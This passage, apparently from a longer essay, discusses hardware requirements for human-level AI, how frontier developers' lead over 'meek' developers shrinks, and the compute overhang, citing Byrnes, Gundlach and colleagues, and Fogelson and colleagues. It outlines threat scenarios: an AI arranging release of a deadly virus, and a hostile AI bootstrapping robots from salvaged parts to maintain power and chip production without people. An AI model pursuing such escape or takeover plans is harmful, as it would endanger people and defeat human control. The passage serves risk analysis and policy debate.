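Some people think the minimum hardware for human-level AI matters less than how a careless person's AI compares with a responsible company's. If a gaming PC can run an AI as capable as a human expert, a company with a hundred thousand GPUs can run something far more capable, and could use it to protect everyone else. Byrnes replies in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* that the company might not use its advantage that way, or might try and fail. He compares this to research that makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them, which hasn't been banned even though the world has many clever people and powerful institutions.

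He thinks a program's absolute capability matters more, meaning what it can do regardless of what others can do. An AI with von Neumann's ability in science could probably arrange the release of a new and deadly virus, and the existence of a cleverer AI elsewhere wouldn't stop the virus from spreading.

Another objection, close to Greenblatt's forecast, is that the first expert-level systems will be so inefficient that they barely run on the world's largest clusters. Byrnes answers that people run far more experiments on small clusters than on huge ones. A start-up or university group might find the method and improve it on the machines it already had. Even if Greenblatt is right, governments would only get some warning before the efficient version arrived, and someone would still have to prepare for it.

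How long a large company's lead lasts depends on how much it gains from extra compute. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that the gain shrinks. They compare a "meek" developer, who always spends $1,000 on a training run, with a frontier developer who starts with the same budget and spends 3.57 times as much each year. Both benefit from chips that improve 1.4-fold a year and algorithms that improve 2.8-fold. The part of a model's prediction error that more compute can remove is 1070 ÷ C^0.155, where C is the effective compute. If $1,000 buys 1e20 FLOP at the start, the formula gives these errors:

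| Years | Frontier budget | Meek error | Frontier error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 3.3 | $67,000 | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 20 | $110 trillion | 0.01 | 0.0002 | 0.01 |

The gap is widest after a little over three years and then closes, even though the difference in spending keeps growing. Nobody could follow the frontier path for 20 years, since the final budget would be about the size of the world's yearly output. But if the frontier developer's spending levelled off, the gap would close sooner. Gundlach and colleagues think large developers can use the years when the gap is wide to learn how to make powerful systems safe before everybody has them.

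Their evidence from real models is mixed. The best models at a fixed low price had been catching up with the best models overall on a hard exam, but the gap for models of a fixed size was steady or growing. They also doubt that the argument holds when AI systems learn from data they generate themselves or when the systems compete against one another.

A follow-up paper, *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), shows that the result depends on the metric. If a score has a maximum, such as 100% on a test, the gap always shrinks towards zero eventually. If it has no maximum, the gap normally lasts, unless the score grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute.

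Two programs can look nearly equal on one measure and very different on another. Suppose one gets each step of a task right 99% of the time and the other 99.9%, a difference of less than one percentage point. If a single mistake ruins the task, the first program has an even chance of finishing a 69-step task, while the second has the same chance of finishing a 693-step task.

Some dangers arise once AI reaches a fixed level of ability, even if other systems are more capable. Any cheap smartphone can now beat the world chess champion, though bigger computers play even better. Helping a novice make a known pathogen may be similar. Fogelson and colleagues conclude that limits on compute can only delay the spread of such abilities. Breaking into computer networks depends more on relative ability, because defenders can use AI to find and repair weaknesses first. The owners of large clusters could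 therefore keep protecting other people from such attacks, if they chose to.

### Compute overhang

A new AI algorithm could run immediately on chips that people already own, whereas a new engine has to be built before anyone can use it. This stock of chips is called the compute overhang.

Byrnes cites a count of 130,000 RTX 4090s sold by early 2023, apparently mostly to people with gaming PCs. The table shows how many copies of a finished expert-level program those cards could have run at human speed, under different estimates of what each copy needs.

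| Estimate | Cards per copy | Copies |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes, one gaming card | 1 | 130,000 |
| Carlsmith, 1e15 FLOP/s | 12 | 11,000 |
| Cannell, limited by memory speed | 100 | 1,300 |
| Top of Carlsmith's range, 1e17 FLOP/s | 1,200 | 110 |

Only the first row would have been realistic, because home internet connections are too slow for cards in different houses to work as one machine. The count is also more than three years old and covers only one model of card. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes expects that there will be enough chips to run hundreds of millions of human-level AIs almost as soon as the first one exists. At 1e14 FLOP/s each, 100 million of them would need 10 million H100s.

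He also thinks this affects whether a hostile AI would need people. He imagines an AI that controls one robot, which builds a second from salvaged car parts, and so on until the robots can maintain the power supply and make new chips. This scenario is much easier to believe if one leftover gaming card can control a robot than if each robot needs 10,000 GPUs.

Some people conclude that discovering the algorithm soon would be safer, while fewer chips exist. Byrnes replies that there are already too many chips for this to help, but that depends on his low estimate of the compute each mind needs. At the Metaculus median of about 160 GPUs per mind, the same 10 million H100s would run only about 60,000 minds, and each year's new chips would still make a large difference.

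A long pause could make the overhang worse. Barnett warns that AI might improve very suddenly when the pause ended and developers could use all their chips for training again. That risk might make governments afraid to end the pause. MIRI's treaty would let factories keep making AI chips but would keep most of the chips in monitored buildings. The monitoring would protect against a newly discovered algorithm only if the algorithm needed more than the 16 H100s that anyone could own without declaring them.
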